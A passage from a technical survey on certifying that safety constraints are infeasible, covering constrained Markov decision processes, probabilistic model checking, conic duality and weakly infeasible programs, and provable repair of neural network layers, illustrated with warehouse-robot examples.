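*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows that the starting distributions for which a list of limits is feasible form a convex set. It also notes that a solution of the dual linear program, whose unknowns are the multipliers, stays valid when the starting distribution changes, because that distribution appears only in the dual's objective. The paper uses this to bound the best achievable reward, but it also lets a designer reuse a certificate of infeasibility. In the example, the multipliers that prove a conflict for β = 1 also prove one for every β above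 0.5.

### A conflict in a single state

The robot has to fetch an item from a crowded shelf, and it may knock something else down while doing so. It has three possible actions:

| Action | Probability of success | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |

The designer requires success with probability at least 0.8 and harm with probability at most 0.1. No single action meets both requirements, but the robot could choose among the actions at random. With only one state, a policy is three action probabilities that add up to 1, and these are also its occupancy measure.

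To test every mixture at once, give both limits a multiplier of 1 and add them. Any policy that satisfies both must have

(success − 0.8) − (harm − 0.1) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is −0.1 for the risky action, −0.25 for the careful one and −0.7 for inaction. For a mixture, it is a weighted average of these numbers, so it can't exceed −0.1. The limits therefore conflict, and the multipliers (1, 1) are the certificate.

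This conflict is harder to remove than the one between the robot's reward requirements, which became feasible after a tiny change to one coefficient. With the success multiplier fixed at 1, any harm multiplier between 0.5 and 6 also proves the conflict. The designer would have to relax the limits considerably. If the cap on harm stays at 0.1, the best policy takes the risky action 20% of the time and the careful one 80%, and succeeds with probability 0.58. If the required success probability stays at 0.8, the probability of harm is at least about 0.24.

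A policy that randomises between actions can satisfy constraints that no deterministic policy can. Suppose the designer lowers the required probability of success to 0.55. The careful action still fails too often and the risky one still does too much harm. But a robot that takes the risky action 15% of the time and the careful one otherwise meets both limits, succeeding with probability 0.56 and doing harm with probability 0.0875. Efroni and colleagues stress that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to be random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. A designer who tested only deterministic policies would wrongly report that these limits conflict.

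### Certificates for many states

With many states, the designer can still combine the limits into one score, but finding the best score now means solving an ordinary MDP. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) use this to build two kinds of certificate, one proving that some policy meets all the bounds and one proving that no policy does. Researchers in their field, probabilistic model checking, analyse random systems such as network protocols. A typical question is whether a system can have at least a 90% chance of reaching its goal while keeping the chance of an error to 20% or less. The paper provides certificates because the tools that answer such questions have had bugs.

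The method first turns every upper bound into a lower bound, so "harm with probability at most 0.1" becomes "no harm with probability at least 0.9". After some preparation, each bound requires the system to end in a set Gᵢ of final states with probability at least λᵢ.

The certificate for a "yes" is a list of numbers y(s, a), each the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s. These numbers must satisfy an undiscounted version of the flow constraints, and the resulting probability of ending in each Gᵢ must be at least λᵢ. Dividing each y(s, a) by the total for state s gives a policy that meets the bounds, as with occupancy measures. Checking y takes only substitution, whereas checking the policy alone would require first computing the probability of ending in each Gᵢ.

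The certificate for a "no" has a multiplier zᵢ ≥ 0 for each bound and a number x(s) for each state. Ending in a state that belongs to Gᵢ earns zᵢ points, and x(s) is an upper limit on the points that any policy can expect from s. To confirm this, a checker tests one inequality for every state and action:

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) + Σ zᵢ P(Gᵢ | s, a)

The first sum covers the next states that aren't final, and the second covers the sets Gᵢ. A policy that met every bound would earn at least Σ zᵢλᵢ points, so no such policy exists if x(start) is less than Σ zᵢλᵢ. For the fetching task with z = (1, 1), the risky action earns 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 points, the careful one 1.45 and inaction 1. The limit x(start) is therefore 1.6, which is less than the required 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so no policy meets both bounds.

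Baier and colleagues derive the second certificate from the first using Farkas' lemma, so exactly one of the two exists for any list of bounds. Their algorithm looks for a certificate for the designer's claim and, if there is none, computes one for the negation. In the worst case, it solves two linear programs instead of one.

A program can easily check a certificate with thousands of entries, but a designer can learn little from it about the cause of a conflict. Baier and colleagues therefore also look for small subsystems. A subsystem keeps some of the states and redirects every transition that leaves them to a dead end, where nothing further happens. To explain a conflict, the designer restates it as a claim about every policy, such as "whatever the robot does, the probability of failure is above 0.2 or the probability of harm is above 0.1". The dead end adds neither failures nor harm,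 so if the claim holds in the subsystem, it also holds in the full environment. The subsystem then shows which part of the environment is enough on its own to make the limits impossible to satisfy together.

The non-zero entries of a certificate identify such a subsystem, so the smallest subsystem comes from the certificate that involves the fewest states. Finding that certificate is much harder than finding an arbitrary one, because it requires a yes-or-no variable for each state.

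Baier and colleagues tested a prototype on models of network protocols, shared resources and sensor networks, with up to 14,727 states. Solving the linear program for a certificate took less than two seconds on average for every model. Building the programs took most of the time, and took 72 seconds for one model with 12,881 states. Storm, an established model checker, answered most of the queries in under 0.1 seconds but didn't produce certificates.

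The search for small subsystems had mixed results. For the model with 12,881 states, 29 states were enough to prove a claim about every policy, and the search took about seven seconds. For one version of the dining philosophers, a standard resource-sharing problem, the smallest subsystem was the entire model. Many searches for subsystems that prove a "yes" hit the five-minute limit, but the best subsystem found by then was often small, such as one with 89 of the 14,727 states in a model of the FireWire protocol. A designer can therefore expect to get a certificate for systems of this size, but it may not provide a short explanation.

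### Requirements about behaviour that never ends

Some requirements concern the pattern of an endless run, such as "the robot keeps returning to its charging dock" or "it eventually answers every stop request". Many of these are ω-regular properties, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the runs that satisfy them. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the certificates to lists of such properties, each with a minimum probability.

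The new difficulty is that two properties may each be achievable with certainty but never in the same run. Suppose the designer wants the robot to keep returning to its dock forever with probability at least 0.5, and to stay away from the dock from some point on with probability at least 0.6. No run can have both properties, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The bounds add up to 1.1, so they conflict. If the bounds were 0.4 and 0.6, the robot could satisfy both by choosing between the two behaviors at the start with those probabilities.

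The algorithm has three main steps:

1. It combines the environment with the automata, so that each state also records how far the run has progressed towards each property.
2. It finds the end components, which are sets of states where the system can stay for ever while moving between all of them. For each of the largest ones, it works out which combinations of properties a run that stays inside can satisfy.
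3. It shrinks each of the largest end components to a single state and adds a final state for every combination that the component allows.

The original question then becomes one about the probabilities of reaching final states, which the earlier certificates can answer.

Each step produces evidence that a checker can test separately. For example, to prove that a set of states is an end component, the algorithm numbers the states so that exactly one is numbered 0 and every other state can step to a lower-numbered one. Every state can therefore reach state 0. A second numbering proves that state 0 can reach all the others. For a "no" answer, the algorithm must also prove that no end component allows the missing combinations. Baier and colleagues prove that a complete certificate exists exactly when the claim is true.

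The certificates grow linearly with the size of the combined model but exponentially with the number of properties. The exponential growth is probably unavoidable for "no" answers. Deciding whether some end component satisfies all the properties at once is NP-complete, so if every "no" answer had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The 2025 tool stores the transition probabilities as fractions and checks its certificates in exact arithmetic, so rounding can't produce a false proof. On 167 benchmark models, certifying the division into end components added less than 25% to the running time in about 88% of cases. The worst cases, which had more than 15 million states or a great many end components, took almost twice as long or timed out. On 165 instances with full lists of properties, certification at most doubled the running time for many but added much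 more for a few. For a safety check that runs once before deployment, even doubling the running time is worthwhile because it lets someone else verify the result.

### How far the limits are from what is possible

Grontas and colleagues have a method that detects when the limits conflict and gives a direction for changing them. It uses two sets of points. D contains the occupancy measures that the environment allows, and C contains every list of numbers that satisfies the designer's limits, whether or not the environment allows it. The limits are feasible exactly when C and D have a point in common. C can be any closed convex set, so the method also covers nonlinear limits.

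The method is the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which is equivalent to the ADMM method for linear programs. It keeps a running point w and repeats three steps:

1. Find the point d in D that best balances a low cost on the main task against closeness to w. This is an ordinary MDP with a quadratic penalty, which an inner loop similar to policy iteration solves.
2. Reflect w through d, which gives 2d − w, and let z be the point of C nearest to the result.
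3. Add z − d to w.

If the limits are feasible, d and z converge under mild conditions to the same point, which is an optimal solution. If they aren't, w grows without bound, but the difference d − z converges to the minimal displacement vector v, the shortest vector from a point of C to a point of D.

The vector v proves the conflict, because v·d is greater than v·z for every d in D and every z in C, so the sets can't meet. It also suggests a way to relax the constraints, because moving all of C by v makes it touch D, and no shorter move does.

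The fetching task shows why a designer should treat this relaxation only as a hint. The nearest point of D is the policy that always takes the careful action. The nearest point of C has a frequency of about 0.10 for the risky action and 1.43 for the careful one, which no robot could achieve. Moving C by the difference between these points lowers the minimum success from 0.8 to 0.5, but it also lowers the maximum harm from 0.1 to 0.05, which is stricter than the designer asked for. With the original harm limit, the robot could have succeeded with probability 0.58. This shift is the shortest in units of action frequency, which have no particular connection with how much the designer cares about each limit.

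The method's main advantage is speed on large problems. On a problem with 5,000 states, ten actions, ten random linear limits and many possible transitions, it took 10.6 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 757 seconds. The method's solution was about 3% worse than Gurobi's, and Gurobi was faster on problems with only 100 states.

Grontas and colleagues demonstrate infeasible limits on a 25×25 grid with 45 obstacles, which an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite corner. Each move has a 5% chance of taking the agent to a random neighbouring square. One limit caps the discounted share of time the agent spends on obstacles. The other, the path bound, caps the discounted share it spends away from its destination. The latter share is 1 if the agent never arrives and 0.396 if it ignores the obstacles and takes the shortest route, equivalent to arriving after about 50 steps.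 They set the path bound at 0.9, which would allow about 230 steps.

| Collision limit | Path bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.9 | Feasible |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 0.9 | Feasible, with a longer route |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.9 | Infeasible; the agent mostly just avoids obstacles |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | Infeasible; the agent mixes an unsafe route with safe wandering |

The policies in the last two rows come as close as possible to satisfying the limits, as measured by the distance from their occupancy measures to C. That doesn't make them safe to use. In the last row, the agent seems to choose at random between taking a route to the destination that is too dangerous and staying in a part of the grid without obstacles. It breaks the collision limit on some runs and never arrives on others, which may be worse than following either policy alone.

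The two "infeasible" results also depend on the tolerances in the algorithm's stopping rule, which flags a problem as infeasible when d has almost stopped changing but still violates a limit by more than a set amount. Slow progress on a feasible problem could meet the same conditions, so the flag alone doesn't prove infeasibility. The default tolerance for violations is about 10⁻⁴, five times the strictest collision limit, so the algorithm could accept a policy that collides six times as often as that limit allows. Grontas and colleagues say they used smaller tolerances for some of the harder combinations.

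When the limits are linear, a designer can turn the flag into a proof that the limits conflict. The second step of the algorithm can produce a multiplier for each limit. The designer weights each cost by its multiplier, adds the results into a single cost, and solves the ordinary MDP that minimises it. If the minimum is greater than the sum of the limits weighted by the same multipliers, no policy can meet all the limits. The proof holds even if the multipliers are inaccurate, as long as none is negative and the lower bound on the minimum is exact.

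### What the result means for other policies

All these methods need a known model. Efroni and colleagues study an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities and costs as it goes, and they assume that some policy satisfies the limits. When the designer knows only a range for each transition probability and wants a policy that works for the whole range, the problem is no longer linear. Tercan and Ozay note that existing approaches either solve bilinear problems, in which unknowns multiply one another, or use heuristics that guarantee only a local solution.

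The methods also need a list of all the states. The grid has 625 states and four actions, so its occupancy measure has 2,500 entries. If 50 yes-or-no features describe the state, there are about 10¹⁵ states, and the linear program is too large to write out.

When the environment's model is known and small enough for the linear program, a conflict found there rules out neural network policies as well as tabular ones. Any policy that acts in the environment has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints, so if no such measure satisfies the limits, no setting of a network's parameters can satisfy them either.

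This conclusion depends on what the state records. Suppose the robot in the fetching task gets a sensor that gives a warning exactly when the risky action would cause harm. The warning occurs 30% of the time, and the other probabilities don't depend on it. If the robot always takes the risky action when there is no warning, and takes it one time in five when there is a warning and the careful action the rest of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.804 and does harm with probability 0.072, so both original limits hold. The earlier certificate was correct for the robot without the sensor, but the sensor splits the single state into two, so the designer has to repeat the check.

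Even if some policy satisfies all the constraints, a restricted class of policies may not contain one that does. Suppose the robot on its way to the loading bay must take the ramp at least half the time and fall with probability at most 0.1. The policy (p, q) = (0.5, 0) satisfies both limits. But if the robot's controller has only one parameter, a general tendency to hurry, then p and q must be equal. Taking the ramp at least half the time then means falling with probability at least 0.25, so this controller can't satisfy both limits. The linear program over occupancy measures would still find them feasible, because it can't include the requirement p = q, which isn't a linear constraint on the frequencies.

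## Convex constraints that are not linear

A linear program can't express a limit on how far new parameters may move from old ones, because such a limit has a curved boundary. The allowed settings still form a convex set, so certificates of infeasibility work in much the same way. However, some infeasible combinations of curved constraints have no certificate of the usual kind, and numerical solvers can misclassify them as feasible.

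### Where curved constraints come from

A designer who trusts a model with parameters θ₀ may accept new parameters θ only if their Euclidean distance from θ₀ is at most r, written ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r. The parameters that satisfy this norm bound form a convex ball around θ₀.

Distance between parameters is a crude guide to behaviour, so designers often limit a statistical divergence instead, including when they fine-tune language models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones. It is convex in the probabilities but generally not in the weights of a neural network. Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore replace it with a quadratic approximation for each small training update. If x is the change in the parameters, the update must satisfy

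½xᵀHx ≤ δ
cᵢ + bᵢ·x ≤ 0 for every safety cost i

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, cᵢ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds limit i, and bᵢ is the gradient of cᵢ. The first condition defines an ellipsoidal trust region. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on this kind of update.

With one safety cost, the two conditions are compatible exactly when the lowest value of c + b·x in the trust region, c − √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b), is at most zero. If H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.02 and b = (3, 4), one update can lower the cost by at most 1, so a policy that exceeds its limit by 1.5 can't get back within it in one update. In this case, Achiam and colleagues ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost the most. A policy outside this update's trust region may still satisfy the limit.

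Curved constraints also arise when a requirement must hold for every reward in a set. In the fetching task, suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for success. The expected rewards of the risky action, the careful action and inaction are then R₀ = (0.9, 0.5, 0). If these are only estimates, the true values R may lie anywhere within a distance ρ of R₀. For a policy with action frequencies d, the worst R in this ball is the one shifted directly against d, and it gives an expected reward of

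R₀·d − ρ‖d‖

Requiring the guaranteed expected reward to meet a minimum threshold replaces infinitely many linear constraints, one for each possible R, with a single convex constraint. With ρ = 0.1, a robot that takes the risky action 20% of the time and the careful one 80% of the time has a guaranteed expected reward of about 0.50, compared with 0.58 under the estimated rewards.

### A disc and two limits

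Suppose a policy exceeds two cost limits, and w = (w₁, w₂) is the change in its two parameters, scaled so that the trust region is the disc ‖w‖ ≤ 1. Meeting the first limit requires w₁ ≥ 0.8, and meeting the second requires w₂ ≥ 0.8. Any two of these three constraints are compatible. The point (0.8, 0) lies in the disc and meets the first limit, (0, 0.8) lies in the disc and meets the second, and (0.8, 0.8) meets both limits.

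The three constraints cannot all be satisfied together. Adding the two limits gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.6, but the largest sum on the disc is √2 ≈ 1.414, at the point where both parameters equal 1/√2. The line w₁ + w₂ = 1.5 therefore strictly separates the disc from the points that meet both limits. Checking this takes no search and no square roots, since 1.5² = 2.25 is more than 2 and 1.5 is less than 1.6. In higher dimensions, a separating hyperplane proves infeasibility in the same way.

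The certificate also remains valid despite some error, because the two sets are about 0.13 apart and adding w₁ to any multiple of w₂ between about 0.31 and 3.25 proves the conflict. Achiam and colleagues used only one cost in their experiments, so their recovery step doesn't address conflicts like this one. Two updates could cover the required distance of 1.13 if the linear approximations of the costs stay accurate over that distance.

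### Multipliers from a dual cone

Conic programming puts linear and curved constraints into one form, Aw − c ∈ K. Here K is a closed convex cone, which contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. Three cones cover most uses:

- The vectors with no negative entries give the linear constraints Aw ≥ c.
- The second-order cone contains every (r, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ r. The disc constraint requires (1, w₁, w₂) to be in this cone.
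- The semidefinite cone contains the symmetric matrices M with vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Such matrices are called positive semidefinite.

The dual cone K* is the set of all y for which y·z ≥ 0 for every z in K. A conic certificate of infeasibility is a y in K* with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀc > 0. This is the certificate from Farkas' lemma with y ∈ K* in place of y ≥ 0, and it rules out a solution for the same reason.

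In the disc example, the multipliers are (1.5, −1, −1) for the disc and (1, 1) for the limits. The second-order cone is its own dual, and (1.5, −1, −1) lies in it because the length of (−1, −1) is less than 1.5. Every point in the disc therefore satisfies 1.5 − w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. Adding the limits w₁ − 0.8 ≥ 0 and w₂ − 0.8 ≥ 0 gives the contradiction −0.1 ≥ 0. Unlike in the linear case, individual multipliers for a cone constraint can be negative, as long as the group lies in the dual cone.

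Conic duality uses the same multipliers to bound an objective. Each suitable y gives a bound on the optimum, and the dual problem is to find the tightest one. In linear programming, the tightest bound equals the optimum whenever the optimum is finite. Liu and Pataki (2015) explain in *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility* that with other cones there may be a gap between the tightest bound and the optimum, or the bounds may approach the optimum without any y attaining it.

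### The Slater condition

The Slater condition prevents both of these failures. It requires some point that satisfies all the constraints, and the non-linear ones strictly. If such a point exists and the optimum is finite, some multipliers give a bound equal to the optimum.

A one-parameter example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose a parameter may change by x, with x² ≤ r², and the designer needs x ≥ g, where g is greater than r. To prove the conflict, multiply the first constraint by λ and add the second:

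λ(r² − x²) + (x − g) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is at most λr² + 1/(4λ) − g. If r is positive, choosing λ = 1/(2r) makes this bound r − g, which is negative. This choice of λ does not depend on g, so the same multiplier works however narrow the conflict is.

If r = 0, the constraint x² ≤ 0 holds at x = 0 but never strictly, so the Slater condition fails. The upper bound is now 1/(4λ) − g, so λ must exceed 1/(4g). Proving that a change of g = 0.001 is impossible requires λ > 250, and no single λ rules out every x > 0. Writing the constraint as x = 0 avoids the problem, because the Slater condition doesn't require linear constraints to hold strictly.

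A solver may also have numerical trouble when the condition fails. *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) adds that satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee stability.

### Conflicts between sets at distance zero

Suppose a robot travels for x hours at y kilometres per hour and must cover at least one kilometre, so xy ≥ 1 with x and y positive. Equivalently, the matrix [[x, 1], [1, y]] must be positive semidefinite. Another rule, written for areas with people, sets y = 0. A robot that never moves can't cover a kilometre, so no x and y satisfy both rules.

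Yet x = 1,000 and y = 0.001 satisfy the matrix constraint and violate the speed rule by only 0.001. Increasing x, with y = 1/x, makes the violation as small as the designer likes. The curve xy = 1 approaches the line y = 0 without touching it, so the two sets are disjoint but the distance between them is zero. Because of this, no line can separate them with a gap on both sides.

The usual certificate therefore doesn't exist. The semidefinite cone is its own dual, so the multipliers for the matrix constraint form a positive semidefinite matrix [[a, c], [c, b]], which gives ax + 2c + by ≥ 0. The equation y = 0 can cancel the by term, but the ax term disappears only if a = 0. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row and column, so c = 0 too. The inequality then reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which is not a contradiction.

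Pataki and Touzov (2021), in *An echelon form of weakly infeasible semidefinite programs*, call such a problem weakly infeasible. In a strongly infeasible problem, the two sets are a positive distance apart, and only these problems have the usual certificate. Pataki and Touzov warn that even the best solvers often mistake weakly infeasible problems for feasible ones. For example, the solver in *Clarabel* (2024) by default allows a constraint error of 10⁻⁸ times a measure of the solution's size. The allowed error therefore grows with the solution, and x = 10,000 with y = 0.0001 would pass.

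Liu and Pataki tested three solvers on 400 weakly infeasible problems with 10×10 matrices. MOSEK identified 11 as infeasible, SeDuMi one and SDPT3 none. When the solvers missed a conflict, they mostly returned an error, which is less misleading than reporting the problem as feasible. In Pataki and Touzov's tests on 80 further problems, MOSEK identified none as infeasible. SDPA-GMP, which can calculate to a precision of 10⁻²⁰⁰, identified 22, of which 20 had only 3×3 matrices. Both pairs of researchers built their problems to be difficult, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary constraints. But Pataki and Touzov also found weak infeasibility in a standard relaxation for minimising a well-known polynomial.

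A tiny change to a weakly infeasible list can make it feasible. If the designer allowed a speed of 0.001 instead of zero, the robot could arrive after 1,000 hours. The designer should therefore check that the constraint has to be exact before trying to prove such a conflict.

### Bounding the parameters

The simplest remedy is to limit the size of the parameters. If a delivery may take at most 24 hours, the speed must be at least 1/24, so the two sets are now 1/24 apart. In general, if two closed convex sets are disjoint and one of them is bounded, they are a positive distance apart and a hyperplane strictly separates them.

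The bound also restores the usual certificate. The multiplier matrix [[1/24, −1], [−1, 24]] is positive semidefinite and gives x/24 − 2 + 24y ≥ 0. Dividing the time limit by 24 gives 1 − x/24 ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 24y − 1 ≥ 0, which contradicts y = 0.

This proof covers only deliveries of up to 24 hours. A looser bound covers more cases but leaves a smaller gap. With a bound of 10⁸ hours, the gap is only 10⁻⁸, which is as small as many solvers' tolerances. The remedy therefore works best when the designer has a practical reason for a moderate bound, as with delivery times.

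### Facial reduction

If the designer has no such bound, facial reduction can find the contradiction directly. In the delivery example, y = 0 puts a zero on the matrix's diagonal, so the whole second row must be zero, but the row also contains a 1. The general procedure repeats this reasoning:

1. Combine the equations into one that forces part of the matrix to be zero.
2. Replace the semidefinite cone with the smaller cone, called a face, whose matrices have zeros there.
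3. Repeat until the Slater condition holds or the equations contradict each other.

The first step alone can't show whether the constraints are feasible. *A combinatorial approach to Ramana's exact dual for semidefinite programming* (Pataki, 2025) gives a feasible system and an infeasible one for which the first step returns the same multipliers. A feasible linear system never needs more than one step, but *On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* (2026) describes a semidefinite system that needs n steps, each forcing one diagonal entry to zero.

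Each step may require solving another semidefinite program, and in general the answer has to be exact. A rounding error that turns a zero into 10⁻⁹ can hide the face. In Pataki and Touzov's tests, one facial reduction program quickly proved infeasibility for all 40 problems in which the pattern of zeros was easy to see. It failed on all 40 mathematically equivalent versions in which they had mixed the equations and changed the coordinates.

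### Exact duals and short certificates

In work first circulated in 1995, Ramana put the whole sequence of reductions into a single semidefinite program. Pataki gives a version of the resulting certificate that exists exactly when the original constraints are infeasible, whether or not the Slater condition holds. For an n×n matrix, the certificate contains the final list of multipliers and n − 1 earlier ones. Each earlier list satisfies conditions that allow it to use the zeros established before it.

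The certificate's size grows only polynomially, but it can still be very large. For a 100×100 matrix and 1,000 equations, writing the system out directly takes about two million unknowns, compared with 5,050 in the original matrix. Pataki says a full implementation may be difficult. He suggests that a few of the extra lists would be enough for several known problems in exact arithmetic, but it is an open question whether this would help real solvers.

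Liu and Pataki's certificates are much easier to read. They combine and reorder the equations, as in ordinary elimination, until a short sequence of them is obviously contradictory. The first equations force parts of the matrix to be zero, and the last then requires a non-negative quantity to equal −1. In the delivery example, the speed rule and the fixed 1 in the matrix already form such a sequence, apart from a change of scale. These certificates can be checked by hand but are harder to find. Pataki and Touzov know of no efficient or stable way to compute their own version for weakly infeasible problems, because computing it also requires solving semidefinite programs exactly.

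### What a solver's "infeasible" proves

Many conic solvers look for a solution and a certificate at the same time. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (Cummins, Santamaria and O'Donoghue, 2026) describes how solvers do this by adding two non-negative variables, τ and κ, to the problem. A positive τ yields a solution, a positive κ yields a certificate, and if both are zero the solver gets neither. Both are always zero for weakly infeasible constraints without an objective, because these have neither a solution nor a certificate of the usual kind.

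In practice, a solver stops when its answer is accurate to within a tolerance. The solver in *QICS* (2024) accepts multipliers as an approximate certificate if the part that fails to cancel is small enough. In the notation used here, if the multipliers are scaled so that yᵀc = 1 and ε is the largest absolute value in yᵀA, any w that satisfies the constraints must have (yᵀA)·w ≥ 1. The absolute values of its entries must therefore add up to at least 1/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the certificate rules out solutions for which this sum is less than 10⁸, but not larger ones.

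For this to be a proof, the multipliers must lie in the dual cone and the calculation must allow for rounding. In the disc example, raising √2 to 1.5 puts the multipliers far enough inside the cone to leave ample margin for rounding error. *The smallest mono-unstable convex polyhedron with point masses* (2023) similarly accepts numerical certificates as rigorous when their margin is large compared with the floating-point precision. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes other methods, such as rounding the multipliers to fractions and adjusting them until the equations hold exactly. But a certificate with rational coefficients doesn't always exist for curved constraints. *Conic programming* (2018) constructs a strongly infeasible semidefinite program that has none.

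A designer should treat solver messages weaker than "infeasible" as "unknown". *Clarabel* reports "near infeasibility" under looser tolerances when it stops early, and *QICS* has a separate status for problems that look ill-posed. "Infeasible" is stronger evidence, but what it proves depends on how large the parameters can be. For the delivery robot, a certificate with ε = 10⁻⁸ proves that no solution exists if deliveries must take less than a day. Without a time limit, it shows only that any solution would take at least 10⁸ hours, or about 11,000 years.

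## Constraints on the parameters of a neural network

The output of a neural network is usually neither linear nor convex in its parameters, so the certificates used for linear and conic constraints don't apply when all the parameters can vary. They still work if the designer freezes every layer but one.

### Changing only the last layer

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer often has no activation function. If the designer freezes all the earlier layers, the last layer receives fixed numbers for each input, so the output is linear in that layer's weights and biases. Checking whether a list of requirements at chosen inputs can all be met is then a linear program.

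Suppose the frozen layers of the warehouse robot's speed controller turn a camera image into two numbers: (1, 0) for a clear aisle, (1, 1) for an aisle with a person in it, and (1, 0.5) for a plastic curtain that the robot may push through. The designer wants a speed of at most 1.2 metres per second in the clear aisle, at most 0.2 near the person, and at least 0.8 at the curtain. The curtain's numbers are the average of the other two pairs. Because the last layer is linear, the speed at the curtain is the average of the other two speeds, so it can't exceed 0.7 and no choice of weights meets all three requirements. Adding the three inequalities with multipliers 1, 1 and 2 confirms this, since the weights cancel and leave the contradiction −0.2 ≥ 0.

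This proof covers only the last layer. If the designer retrained the earlier layers so that the curtain produced (1, 0.2), the speed there could reach 1.0, and the requirements would be compatible.

### Repairing an earlier layer

A weight in an earlier layer affects the output by changing the values that pass through the hidden units and by changing which units are active, meaning their ReLU input is positive. The second effect makes the output switch from one linear formula to another as the weight changes.

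Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two effects by running two copies of the network. The first copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The second copy, the value channel, uses those on–off settings to compute the output. The designer changes only the second copy's weights. For any input, the output is then exactly linear in the weights of any one layer of the value channel. For smooth activation functions, the value channel replaces each function with its tangent at the point that the activation channel computed.

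In their example, a small network outputs −0.5 at the input 0.5 and −1 at the input 1.5. The designer wants the first output to lie between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₁ to Δ₄ are changes to the first layer's parameters, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

A linear program finds the repair with the smallest total change, Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

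The method can also handle infinitely many inputs when the activation function is piecewise linear, like ReLU. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. Changing the value channel doesn't move these regions. A set of linear inequalities on the output therefore holds throughout a polytope of inputs exactly when it holds at the corners of every region inside the polytope.

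Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, which they cut down to nine classes. It classified only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult photographs correctly. For each of ten layers, they tried to correct all 752 by changing only that layer. The program found a repair for seven layers, timed out on one, and proved that no change to either of the other two alone would correct all 752. The repair that best preserved accuracy on ordinary images lowered it by 5.3 percentage points and took eight and a half minutes. Gradient descent on all the parameters also corrected all 752, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13 to 15 points.

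### What "no repair exists" covers

The two negative results for SqueezeNet are proofs about two layers, so they do not contradict the seven successful repairs or the solution that gradient descent found by changing every parameter.

They are also proofs about the decoupled network, which can differ from the original in both directions. Take a single unit that outputs ReLU(wx), with the input x = 1:

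- **The repair program fails although a solution exists.** The original weight is −1 and the designer requires an output of at least 1. The activation channel has switched the unit off, so the decoupled output is zero whatever the new weight is. In the ordinary network, w = 1 meets the requirement.
- **The repair program succeeds although no ordinary solution exists.** The original weight is 1 and the designer requires an output of at most −1. The unit is on, so a value weight of −1 gives −1. An ordinary ReLU can't output a negative number.

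For the last layer the two kinds of network agree, because its weights don't switch any unit on or off.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested repairs on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,350 parameters, which broke a safety property on some of its five-dimensional inputs. They repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21 seconds by changing the last layer. The linear program had no solution for any other layer. But the safety property allows either of two pieces of advice to the pilot, and a linear program can't express that choice, so they required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher at each point. The negative results apply to this stricter requirement. A change to another layer might have satisfied the original property, with the network giving the other advice at some points.

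### Keeping the original architecture

A designer who can't deploy a decoupled network needs a way to repair the ordinary one. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Changing only these parameters avoids products of unknowns, but units can still switch on and off. For each input in the specification, the method therefore adds linear constraints that hold each unit in a chosen state, such as its state in the original network. The constraints imply the original requirement, so any solution gives an ordinary network that meets it. The method runs in polynomial time and works on large image classifiers such as VGG19 and ResNet152.

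The added constraints make the problem a restriction, which means they can rule out some of the original problem's solutions but can't add new ones. Any solution to the restriction therefore shows that the original constraints can all be satisfied together, but failing to find one doesn't show that they can't. For example, if the program keeps the unit with weight −1 switched off, it can't find the solution w = 1.

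This method and its predecessor handle a polytope of inputs by listing its corners, whose number can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids the list by calculating an upper and a lower bound on every unit over the whole input region, with the new parameters as unknowns. For example, if w is an unknown weight, any v that satisfies the two linear constraints v ≥ 0 and v ≥ w is an upper bound on xw for every input x between 0 and 1. Their method carries such bounds through the network and requires the final bounds to lie within the allowed outputs.

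The bounds can be too loose because the method bounds each unit separately. Suppose two hidden units both output x, and the network outputs their difference, which is always zero. The method bounds each unit between 0 and 1 but ignores that the two are equal, so its upper bound on the difference is 1. If the designer requires an output of at most 0.5, the method rejects these parameters even though they meet the requirement.

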